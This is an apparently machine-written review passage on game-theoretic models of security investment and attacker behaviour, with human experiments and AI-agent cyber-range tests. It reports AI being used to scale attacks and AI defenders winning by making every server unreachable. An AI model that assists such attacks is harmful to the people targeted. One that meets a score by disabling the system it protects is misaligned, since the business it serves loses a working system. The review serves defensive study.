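In one of their models, an attacker can strike either a single firm or an AI model that many firms share. The damage from striking the shared model grows with the number of firms using it, but the cost of breaking in and the expected punishment do not. The shared model therefore becomes the better target above some number of users. In their examples, that threshold is 4.7 users for an attacker who mainly wants disruption and 35.8 for one who wants profit and fears punishment. If 20 firms shared a model, only the first attacker would strike it.

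Defenders could not tell from records of past incidents which attacker to expect. Nagaraj and Lee point out that profit-seeking criminals cause most incidents and tend to avoid well-defended shared systems. An attacker who wants to bring down the whole system may not appear in the records until they attack. In their example, such attacks are 4% of outcomes, so the average loss in the worst 4% is the catastrophic loss, whatever ordinary crime costs. A longer record of ordinary crime would not improve the estimate of that average.

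#### Attack costs are changing

Even a good estimate of attack costs could soon be out of date. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks. In a case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. In another case, reported in June, attackers had AI agents look for new techniques in security research and test malicious code against different security products.

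Defenders' costs are changing too. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could help overstretched security teams detect threats and repair weaknesses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help more. A modeller therefore cannot assume the attacker's costs will fall faster than the defender's.

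Experts told GAO that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing how well generative AI performs in attack or defence. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that realistic tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are much more complex and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

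The effect of lowering the attack cost depends on the model. In the fixed version of the Internet game, the cost is already less than 0.2% of the expected gain, so reducing it further would change nothing. In the three-site example, cutting it from 9 to 4.5 raises the number of monitors needed for deterrence from 2.54 to 2.77.

### The argument over invented inputs

Modellers have good reasons to invent inputs, because serious deliberate attacks are too rare to give reliable frequencies and organisations have reasons not to disclose their weaknesses. Several experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge.

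Invented inputs also let a researcher change one thing at a time. Nagaraj and Lee gradually change the threat from an accident, which happens regardless of the defences, to an attacker who responds to them. In their example, this raises the probability of a catastrophe from 0.39 to 0.71. This comparison would be hard to make from historical records, because real accidents and attacks differ in many other ways.

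One objection from risk analysis is that a calculation cannot be more reliable than its inputs. The figure of 39.1%, despite its apparent precision, comes from an invented network with invented costs. Modellers can also choose values that make an effect easy to see. In Kearns and Ortiz's airline simulation, tipping occurred only because the chance of losing a plane to a transferred bag was implausibly high. Using a real network map can make the problem worse by making the invented numbers attached to it seem more credible.

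Nagaraj and Lee reply that their parameters are illustrative, that their contribution is the model's structure, and that calibration remains the central open problem. This is a fair defence of the claim that firms under-invest, but not of the 39.1% figure.

A better argument for using a model is that decisions made without one also rest on assumptions. A manager who guards three sites equally is assuming that they are equally dangerous. In the three-site example, that mistake raised expected harm from 39.1 to 60. Using a model at least makes the assumption explicit, so someone can challenge it.

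Nagaraj and Lee also argue that fitting a model to past losses would be misleading, because the record leaves out the attackers who matter most. They prefer tests that impose a scenario, such as the European Central Bank's 2024 exercise, which assumed that an attack had already succeeded. Such a test shows how well firms would cope with an attack, without requiring a guess at its probability. But the right amount to spend on prevention depends on that probability, so the test cannot determine it.

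### Varying the inputs

Modellers accused of picking convenient numbers usually respond with a *sensitivity sweep*, which recalculates the result for a range of values. Suppose the three-site defender has one monitor but does not know the exact transfer risk from A to each other site.

| Transfer risk from A to each other site | Best coverage at A | Best coverage at B and C, each | Expected harm |
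|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 36.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 39.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40.0 |

A gets the most coverage in every case, and expected harm changes little. The defender can therefore act without knowing the exact transfer risk, as long as it is within this range.

Varying one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. In the fixed version of the Internet game, raising the attack cost from 1 million to 50 million does not stop the attack. Nor does cutting the loss at each site from 600 million to 30 million. With both changes, the attacker does not attack, because an attack would cost 50 million for an expected gain of 27 million.

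Drawing several inputs at random together can find such combinations, but only among the inputs that vary. Chan and colleagues varied the losses, protection costs and risks but kept the attack cost constant, so their random versions could not have found this one. The modeller also still chooses the ranges, and an average over many draws can hide bad cases. In one set of 100 runs on generated seven-location networks, Lin and colleagues found that an approximate method changed the defender's result by about 0.2% on average but almost 16% in the worst run.

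Simulation can replace some guesses. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) estimates payoffs by repeatedly simulating combinations of attack and defence. Each estimate has a margin of error that shrinks with more runs. The margins all hold at once with a chosen probability, even if early results determine which combinations to simulate next.

These margins cover only chance differences between runs. When a model that needs less computation fills in combinations that nobody simulated, it can add errors that do not show up in the data. If the simulated attacker behaves differently from real ones, more runs will make the answer more precise but still wrong. The 2017 paper suggests inferring the game itself from data as another approach for future work.

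#### Planning for the worst case

In a worst-case method, the defender plans for the most harmful attacker within a stated range. If an attack in the three-site example costs between 9 and 20, a defender with 2.54 monitors can deter every attacker in that range. That is 0.56 more than the 1.98 monitors needed to deter only an attacker with a cost of 20. But the defender still has to know the lowest plausible cost. If it could be zero, only full coverage of all three sites would be enough.

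Nagaraj and Lee use a more elaborate version. Their attacker can make large losses more frequent and more severe, but pays more the further the pattern of losses moves from the one expected without an attack. The expected harm from sudden large losses is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the attacker's budget multiplied by the average size of such a loss. Harm doubles if $s$ is 0.5 and increases tenfold if it is 0.9. If $s$ reaches 1, there is no finite worst case. The method therefore replaces a guess about attack probabilities with a guess about the attacker's budget. A hard limit on the largest possible loss, such as a cap on the payments an AI agent can make, guarantees a finite answer for any finite budget.

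### Directions, thresholds and magnitudes

Some conclusions depend on the invented values much more than others do. The table includes another result from Nagaraj and Lee, about a defender who divides a budget between detection and prevention. They assume that detection pushes attackers towards methods it cannot catch. The defender should therefore spend the whole budget on prevention when attacker capability is above a certain level.

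| Conclusion | Type | Effect of changing an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that can infect others invest too little in prevention | Direction | None, unless firms already choose the maximum |
| No site invests in the fixed Internet game | Threshold | If protection costs a tenth as much, this takes about 9,000 targets instead of 900 |
| A shared AI model is the best target above 4.7 users | Threshold | Rises to 35.8 for a different type of attacker |
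| Spend nothing on detection if attacker capability is above 2.46 | Threshold | Rises to 18.2 if the defence budget doubles |
| A compulsory minimum reduces expected harm by 39.1% | Magnitude | Falls to about 18% if prevention costs twice as much |

When every influence in a model works in the same direction, the direction of the effect is the safest conclusion to draw. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, firms under-invest whatever the exact costs and losses, because one firm's prevention affects the others only by protecting them. The conclusion can still be wrong if the model leaves something out. If an attacker can see the defences and move to an easier target, one firm's prevention can also harm others, and firms may invest too much.

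When a model includes both effects, whether protecting one site helps or harms the others can depend on an invented number. In the three-site example, protecting A harms B and C if the transfer risk from A is below 0.25 and helps them if it is above.

Thresholds are more fragile, and some are hard to use. Nobody knows how to tell whether a real attacker's capability is above or below 2.46, because the scale has no units. A threshold is more useful when it depends on something a defender can look up. For example, a network operator can compare the price of protection with the loss from an attack, then work out how many equally attractive targets it would take for protection to stop being worthwhile.

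The sizes of the losses are the least reliable numbers, but a defender may not need them. If every loss in the three-site example doubled, expected harm would double too, but the best coverage with one monitor would stay the same. To place that monitor, the defender only needs to know how harmful an attack on each site would be relative to the others. Deciding whether to buy a second monitor does require an estimate of the losses themselves.

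## Tests with human players and working systems

When protecting one site is worthwhile only if the others are protected too, everyone investing and nobody investing can both be equilibria. In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran (2010) had 95 students play for small sums of money to test which equilibrium people reach.

In the basic version, seven players each received 30 cents a round and could lose 24 cents of it. Each could invest 4 cents in protection. If nobody invested, each player had a 40% chance of a loss. Investing alone reduced a player's risk only to 38%, but if all seven invested, each player's risk fell to 8%. Investing therefore paid only if at least five of the other six players also invested. On average, each player would earn 24.1 cents a round if everyone invested and 20.4 cents if nobody did.

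Shafran also tested two subsidies. One halved the price of protection for all seven players. The other simulated free protection for two of the seven, leaving five players to choose.

| Version | Others who must invest to make investing worthwhile | Share of choices to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| Half price for everyone | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| Free protection for two | 3 of the other 4 choosing | 43% |

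Only about 3% of the first 15 rounds ended with everyone or nobody investing, and the groups did not move towards either outcome over time. The basic game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player invests 81% of the time. Halving the price lowers this equilibrium rate to 35%, but the real players invested more when the price was halved.

After each round, players learned how many others had invested, but this had little effect on their choices. They were no more likely to invest after a round in which investing would have been the best reply to the others' choices. They reacted more to their own luck. Those who had not invested were about nine percentage points more likely to invest after a loss, even though the loss did not change the odds in the next round.

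Paying for a lower risk seems to have made coordination harder. In another version of the game, protection was free but less effective, so that each choice had the same average payoff as in the original. Groups reached an equilibrium in 10 of 100 rounds of this version, and in 4 of 100 when they returned to the original.

When two players received free protection, investment among the rest was only about six percentage points higher, and the difference may have been due to chance. The result does not refute the theory of tipping, because two guaranteed investors were too few on their own to make investing worthwhile for the others, though five would have been enough.

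Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, also found that players often failed to coordinate when they chose simultaneously. Players coordinated more often when their own investment could prevent the largest single threat they faced, and when they could decide when to move, so that some chose after others. An airline that screens early and publicly might therefore encourage others to follow. Shafran's game had no stage for making promises, so it does not test whether a promise alone would be enough to encourage them.

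*Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) compared a prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs were certain with a security version in which players risked a loss. Players cooperated much more when payoffs were certain. When losses depended on chance, players responded both to what their partner had done and to whether they had suffered a loss. Experiments with certain payoffs may therefore make voluntary investment in security look easier than it is.

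### Choosing the better option most of the time

Shafran's players invested more when it paid better, but they did not all switch at once. *Quantal response* is a model of this kind of behaviour, in which people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If option $j$ has an expected value of $U_j$, the probability of choosing it is

$$\sigma_j = \frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

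The parameter $\lambda$ measures how closely choices follow value. At zero, every option is equally likely. As $\lambda$ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best option.

The model fits Shafran's averages fairly well. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.28% of payoff reproduces the 37% investment rate in the basic game. The same value predicts 56% at half price and 44% with free protection for two, compared with observed rates of 63% and 43%. This calculation ignores the higher stakes that some groups played for. The model also leaves out players' reactions to recent losses, so it can match the averages without explaining individual choices.

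Security researchers mostly use quantal response to model attackers. If the defender in the three-site example covers each site a third of the time, an attacker who optimises perfectly always strikes A, where a strike is worth 60, compared with 33.3 at each of the other two sites. An attacker with a $\lambda$ of 0.05 strikes A 65% of the time, and one with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 strikes it 88% of the time.

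A defender who expects an attacker to make mistakes can exploit them, but the gain may be small. Against an attacker with a $\lambda$ of 0.05, the best coverage is about 0.61 at A and 0.19 at each of B and C. This reduces expected harm from 39.1 to 38.8. If the attacker makes no mistakes, expected harm under the same coverage rises to 40.4.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Nguyen and colleagues that supported the quantal model in experiments with people, and reports that such studies typically find a $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2. It also describes a rival method, MATCH, which limits the damage from an attacker's deviations without predicting them. MATCH can do better than quantal methods if the defender's estimate of $\lambda$ is wrong.

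### Planning for an imperfect attacker

Rahman and colleagues tested the value of quantal planning in simulated computer networks. Their main example has 16 locations with real software vulnerabilities. The defender places a decoy at one location, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker knows these probabilities and attacks one location. Damage does not spread.

The researchers compared two plans. The standard plan assumes a perfect attacker who breaks ties between equally attractive locations in the defender's favour. The quantal plan assumes an attacker who makes mistakes. In each of four games, they tested every pairing of six values of $\lambda$ that the defender might assume with six that the attacker might actually have. The quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons.

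They then varied five features of the game, with five values of each. The quantal plan did better in all 25 settings.

| Feature varied | Range | Reported gain over the standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for trapping the attacker | 2 to 20 | 77% to 175% |
| Penalty if the attacker avoids the decoy | 3 to 30 | 73% to 95% |
| Ratio of reward to penalty | 2:13 to 13:2 | 71% to 144% |
| All costs | A quarter to four times the original | 84% to 88% |
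| Adjustment for cyber and physical consequences | None to about twice the original | 46% to 85% |

The absolute gains in the main game are much smaller, ranging from 0.03 to 0.49 points. The average gain of 0.19 improves the defender's payoff of about −77.4 by about 0.25%. The main game's reward of 5 and penalty of 10 are also among the 25 settings, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Rahman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs for each setting and do not give the absolute gains. Percentages can mislead here because they depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. A gain of 0.19 would be 19% if the original payoff were −1.

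The gain was larger when the researchers scored the same vulnerabilities with an older system. Under the standard plan, the defender was predicted to get −63.1 but got about −80. Against an attacker with a $\lambda$ of 2, the defender got −65.5 under the quantal plan, which was roughly 14 points, or 18%, better.

Most of the difference comes from ties, because a quantal attacker chooses each tied location equally often. Shifting the probabilities slightly to break a tie has little effect on an attacker who makes mistakes. When $\lambda$ is 2, one of two locations must be worth 1.1 points more than the other for the attacker to choose it nine times out of ten.

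In the earlier variation of the three-site example, where the defender loses 500 if an attack enters at C, the standard plan's expected loss is 39.1 on the assumption that the attacker breaks the tie by choosing A or B. A quantal attacker strikes C a third of the time, which raises the expected loss to about 157.

Rahman and colleagues also tried attackers who did not follow the quantal formula. Across 18 attackers, including some quantal ones, the quantal plan did better against 12, about equally well against two and slightly worse against four. Those four always or often chose the single best target, and the plan did worse against them by 0.12 to 0.24 points. All the attackers were simulated, so the study tests how well the plan works when its assumptions are wrong, not how real intruders choose targets.

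Values of $\lambda$ from experiments with people may not carry over to these networks either. Payoffs here run to about 100 points, and an attacker with a $\lambda$ of 2 is about seven times as likely to choose a location worth one point more, so it makes only small mistakes. In a game with smaller payoffs, an attacker with the same $\lambda$ would be much more careless.

### Defenders who misjudge probabilities

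Defenders make mistakes too. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, represent this with a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec. A true probability $p$ feels like

$$w(p) = \exp\bigl[-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\bigr]$$

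If $\alpha$ is 1, the defender perceives probabilities correctly, and lower values mean greater distortion. At 0.6, the defender perceives a probability of 1% as 8% and one of 90% as 77%.

In this model, an intruder moves along links from one system to the next, and spending $x$ on a link reduces the chance of getting through it to $e^{-x}$. The chance of completing a route therefore depends only on total spending along it. The best way to protect one target is to spend everything on the smallest set of links that includes at least one link from every route to it.

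A defender who misjudges probabilities spreads the money more widely, because the first small amount spent on an unprotected link seems to them to achieve more than the same amount added to a well-protected one. Suppose every route begins with the same link, then follows one of two branches with two links each, and ends with another shared link. With a budget of 6, a defender who judges correctly can put it all on one shared link, leaving the intruder a 0.25% chance of success. A defender with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 puts 2 on each shared link and 0.5 on each of the four branch links. The intruder uses only one branch, so the sixth of the budget spent on the other is wasted, and the chance of success rises to 0.67%.

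The same error can help a neighbour. In another example from Abdallah and colleagues, an intruder must pass through the first defender's site to reach the second's. The first defender has a budget of 5 and the second has 20. If both judge probabilities correctly, the second spends everything on the final link to its own site, which does not protect the first. With an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the second also spends some of its budget on earlier links that protect both sites. The total expected cost falls by 93%, from 16.42 to 1.13.

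Neither budget changes in this example, but the second defender's error happens to move money to where it protects both sites. Misjudgment can also make the total worse, as in the paper's case study of an electricity system with solar generation and vehicle charging. There, the harm from misjudgment, measured against the best joint plan, grows with the defenders' budget.

*Morshed* (2020) and *BASCPS* (2020) describe experiments in which 145 students divided 24 units of defence among the links of a network. Each student played ten rounds per network and learned after each round whether the defence had worked. According to *Morshed*, students received $5 for taking part, plus $7.50 for each network in which the defence held in a randomly chosen round.

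In *BASCPS*, players learned over the rounds to spend more, on average, on the most important link, but their tendency to spread units across other links declined only slightly. The paper models this tendency separately from misjudged probabilities, since people may simply prefer to divide their resources. Training people to judge probabilities better might therefore not be enough to make them concentrate their defences. Each student defended a whole network, so the experiment does not test whether one owner's mistakes help another.

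### An attacker who knows how the defender learns

Many models assume that the attacker knows the defender's probabilities and that they stay fixed. An automated defence may instead change them as it gains experience, and an attacker who understands how it learns can influence those changes.

*Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* simulates an attacker that knows the defender's learning rule and sees every action. The defender estimates how well each action works in each situation and updates these estimates after every result. It chooses actions using the quantal formula, with the estimates as the values. The attacker can therefore calculate the defender's current probabilities and predict how its next attack will change them.

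The simulation uses three linked assets with invented values of 10, 10 and 20. At each stage, each side chooses one asset to attack or defend, or does nothing. An attacker who planned several moves ahead gained more than one who knew the defender's estimates but chose each move for its immediate reward. The attacker therefore benefited from knowing how the defender learns, beyond knowing its current probabilities.

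When the defender chose more randomly, the attacker's advantage over an ordinary learning opponent shrank, but the attacker's total reward rose. More randomness makes the defender harder to manipulate but leads it to choose worse defences more often. An attacker cannot manipulate a fixed random schedule in this way, but such a schedule cannot adapt to new threats. The simulated attacker is an extreme case, since a real one would rarely see every action or know the exact learning rule.

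### Patrol schedules in the field

Several agencies have used security games to plan real patrols. Kim and colleagues list Los Angeles International Airport, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard, and describe extensions to wildlife and fisheries protection. Rahman and colleagues report that PROTECT, a system for guarding US ports, was the first deployed system to use quantal response.

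Kim and colleagues credit security games with saving the US government more than $100 million, but the savings do not show whether harm fell. They give no figures on harm, detections or unpredictability for the airport, the air marshals, the Coast Guard or wildlife patrols.

Harm is hard to measure at airports and ports because attacks are rare. Suppose a site has a 2% chance of being attacked each year and a new patrol schedule halves it. The chance of ten years without an attack rises only from 82% to 90%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the schedule worked. An agency can measure unpredictability much sooner, for instance by checking whether someone who has studied past patrols can guess the next one, but an unpredictable schedule can still protect the wrong sites.

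Poaching is more common, so rangers can count snares and dead animals, but finding more snares could mean better patrols or more poaching. An agency could separate the two by assigning patrol schedules to similar areas at random and then searching all the areas equally thoroughly.

### Defenders on a practice network

Researchers can observe many attacks on a *cyber range*, a network built for practising attack and defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and defend two such networks in 60-minute sessions. The attacker scored by capturing flags, markers placed on the target machines. The table gives the results when both sides used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that others have since overtaken.

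| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender at a chokepoint | 4 of 6 | 18, 20 or 21 of 30, depending on its position |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender with access to every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The number of protected machines mattered more than the number of defenders. On the larger network, 30 separate defenders cost $63 to run, while one central defender achieved the same result for $1.31. A model that measured capacity by counting defenders would not capture this difference.

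The attacker could also easily avoid the supposed chokepoints. On the smaller network, the attacker went through a second, equivalent web server. The larger network had ten such servers, and one of the three defender positions was on a machine the attacker never reached. These results do not contradict Abdallah and colleagues' advice to protect the links every route must cross, because a single defender could not cover all the ways in.

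The defenders protected the larger network completely by making every server unreachable. That counts as a perfect defence if the only measure is captured flags, but a business could not operate that way. The differences between chokepoint positions may be due to chance, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report only one result for each.

Defenders with access to the whole system did not always succeed on more realistic networks. In one exercise, a team of defending agents with a 30-minute head start reduced the number of compromised machines from 11 to 6 and tripled the time the attacker needed. The attacker still gained control of the network, partly because the defenders had left their monitoring system poorly protected. In another exercise, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to zero.

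An attacker on a cyber range can choose its targets and move from one machine to the next, as in many models of interdependent sites. But the defenders all worked for the same side, so none could gain by diverting an attack to another. Shafran's players had separate interests, but their losses came by chance. None of these tests combines separate owners, damage that spreads and an attacker who chooses where to strike. They therefore do not test Lou and colleagues' prediction that owners will overspend to divert attacks when links are weak and underspend when links are strong. A cyber range could test this by giving each machine an owner who pays for its defence and loses money only when that machine is compromised.
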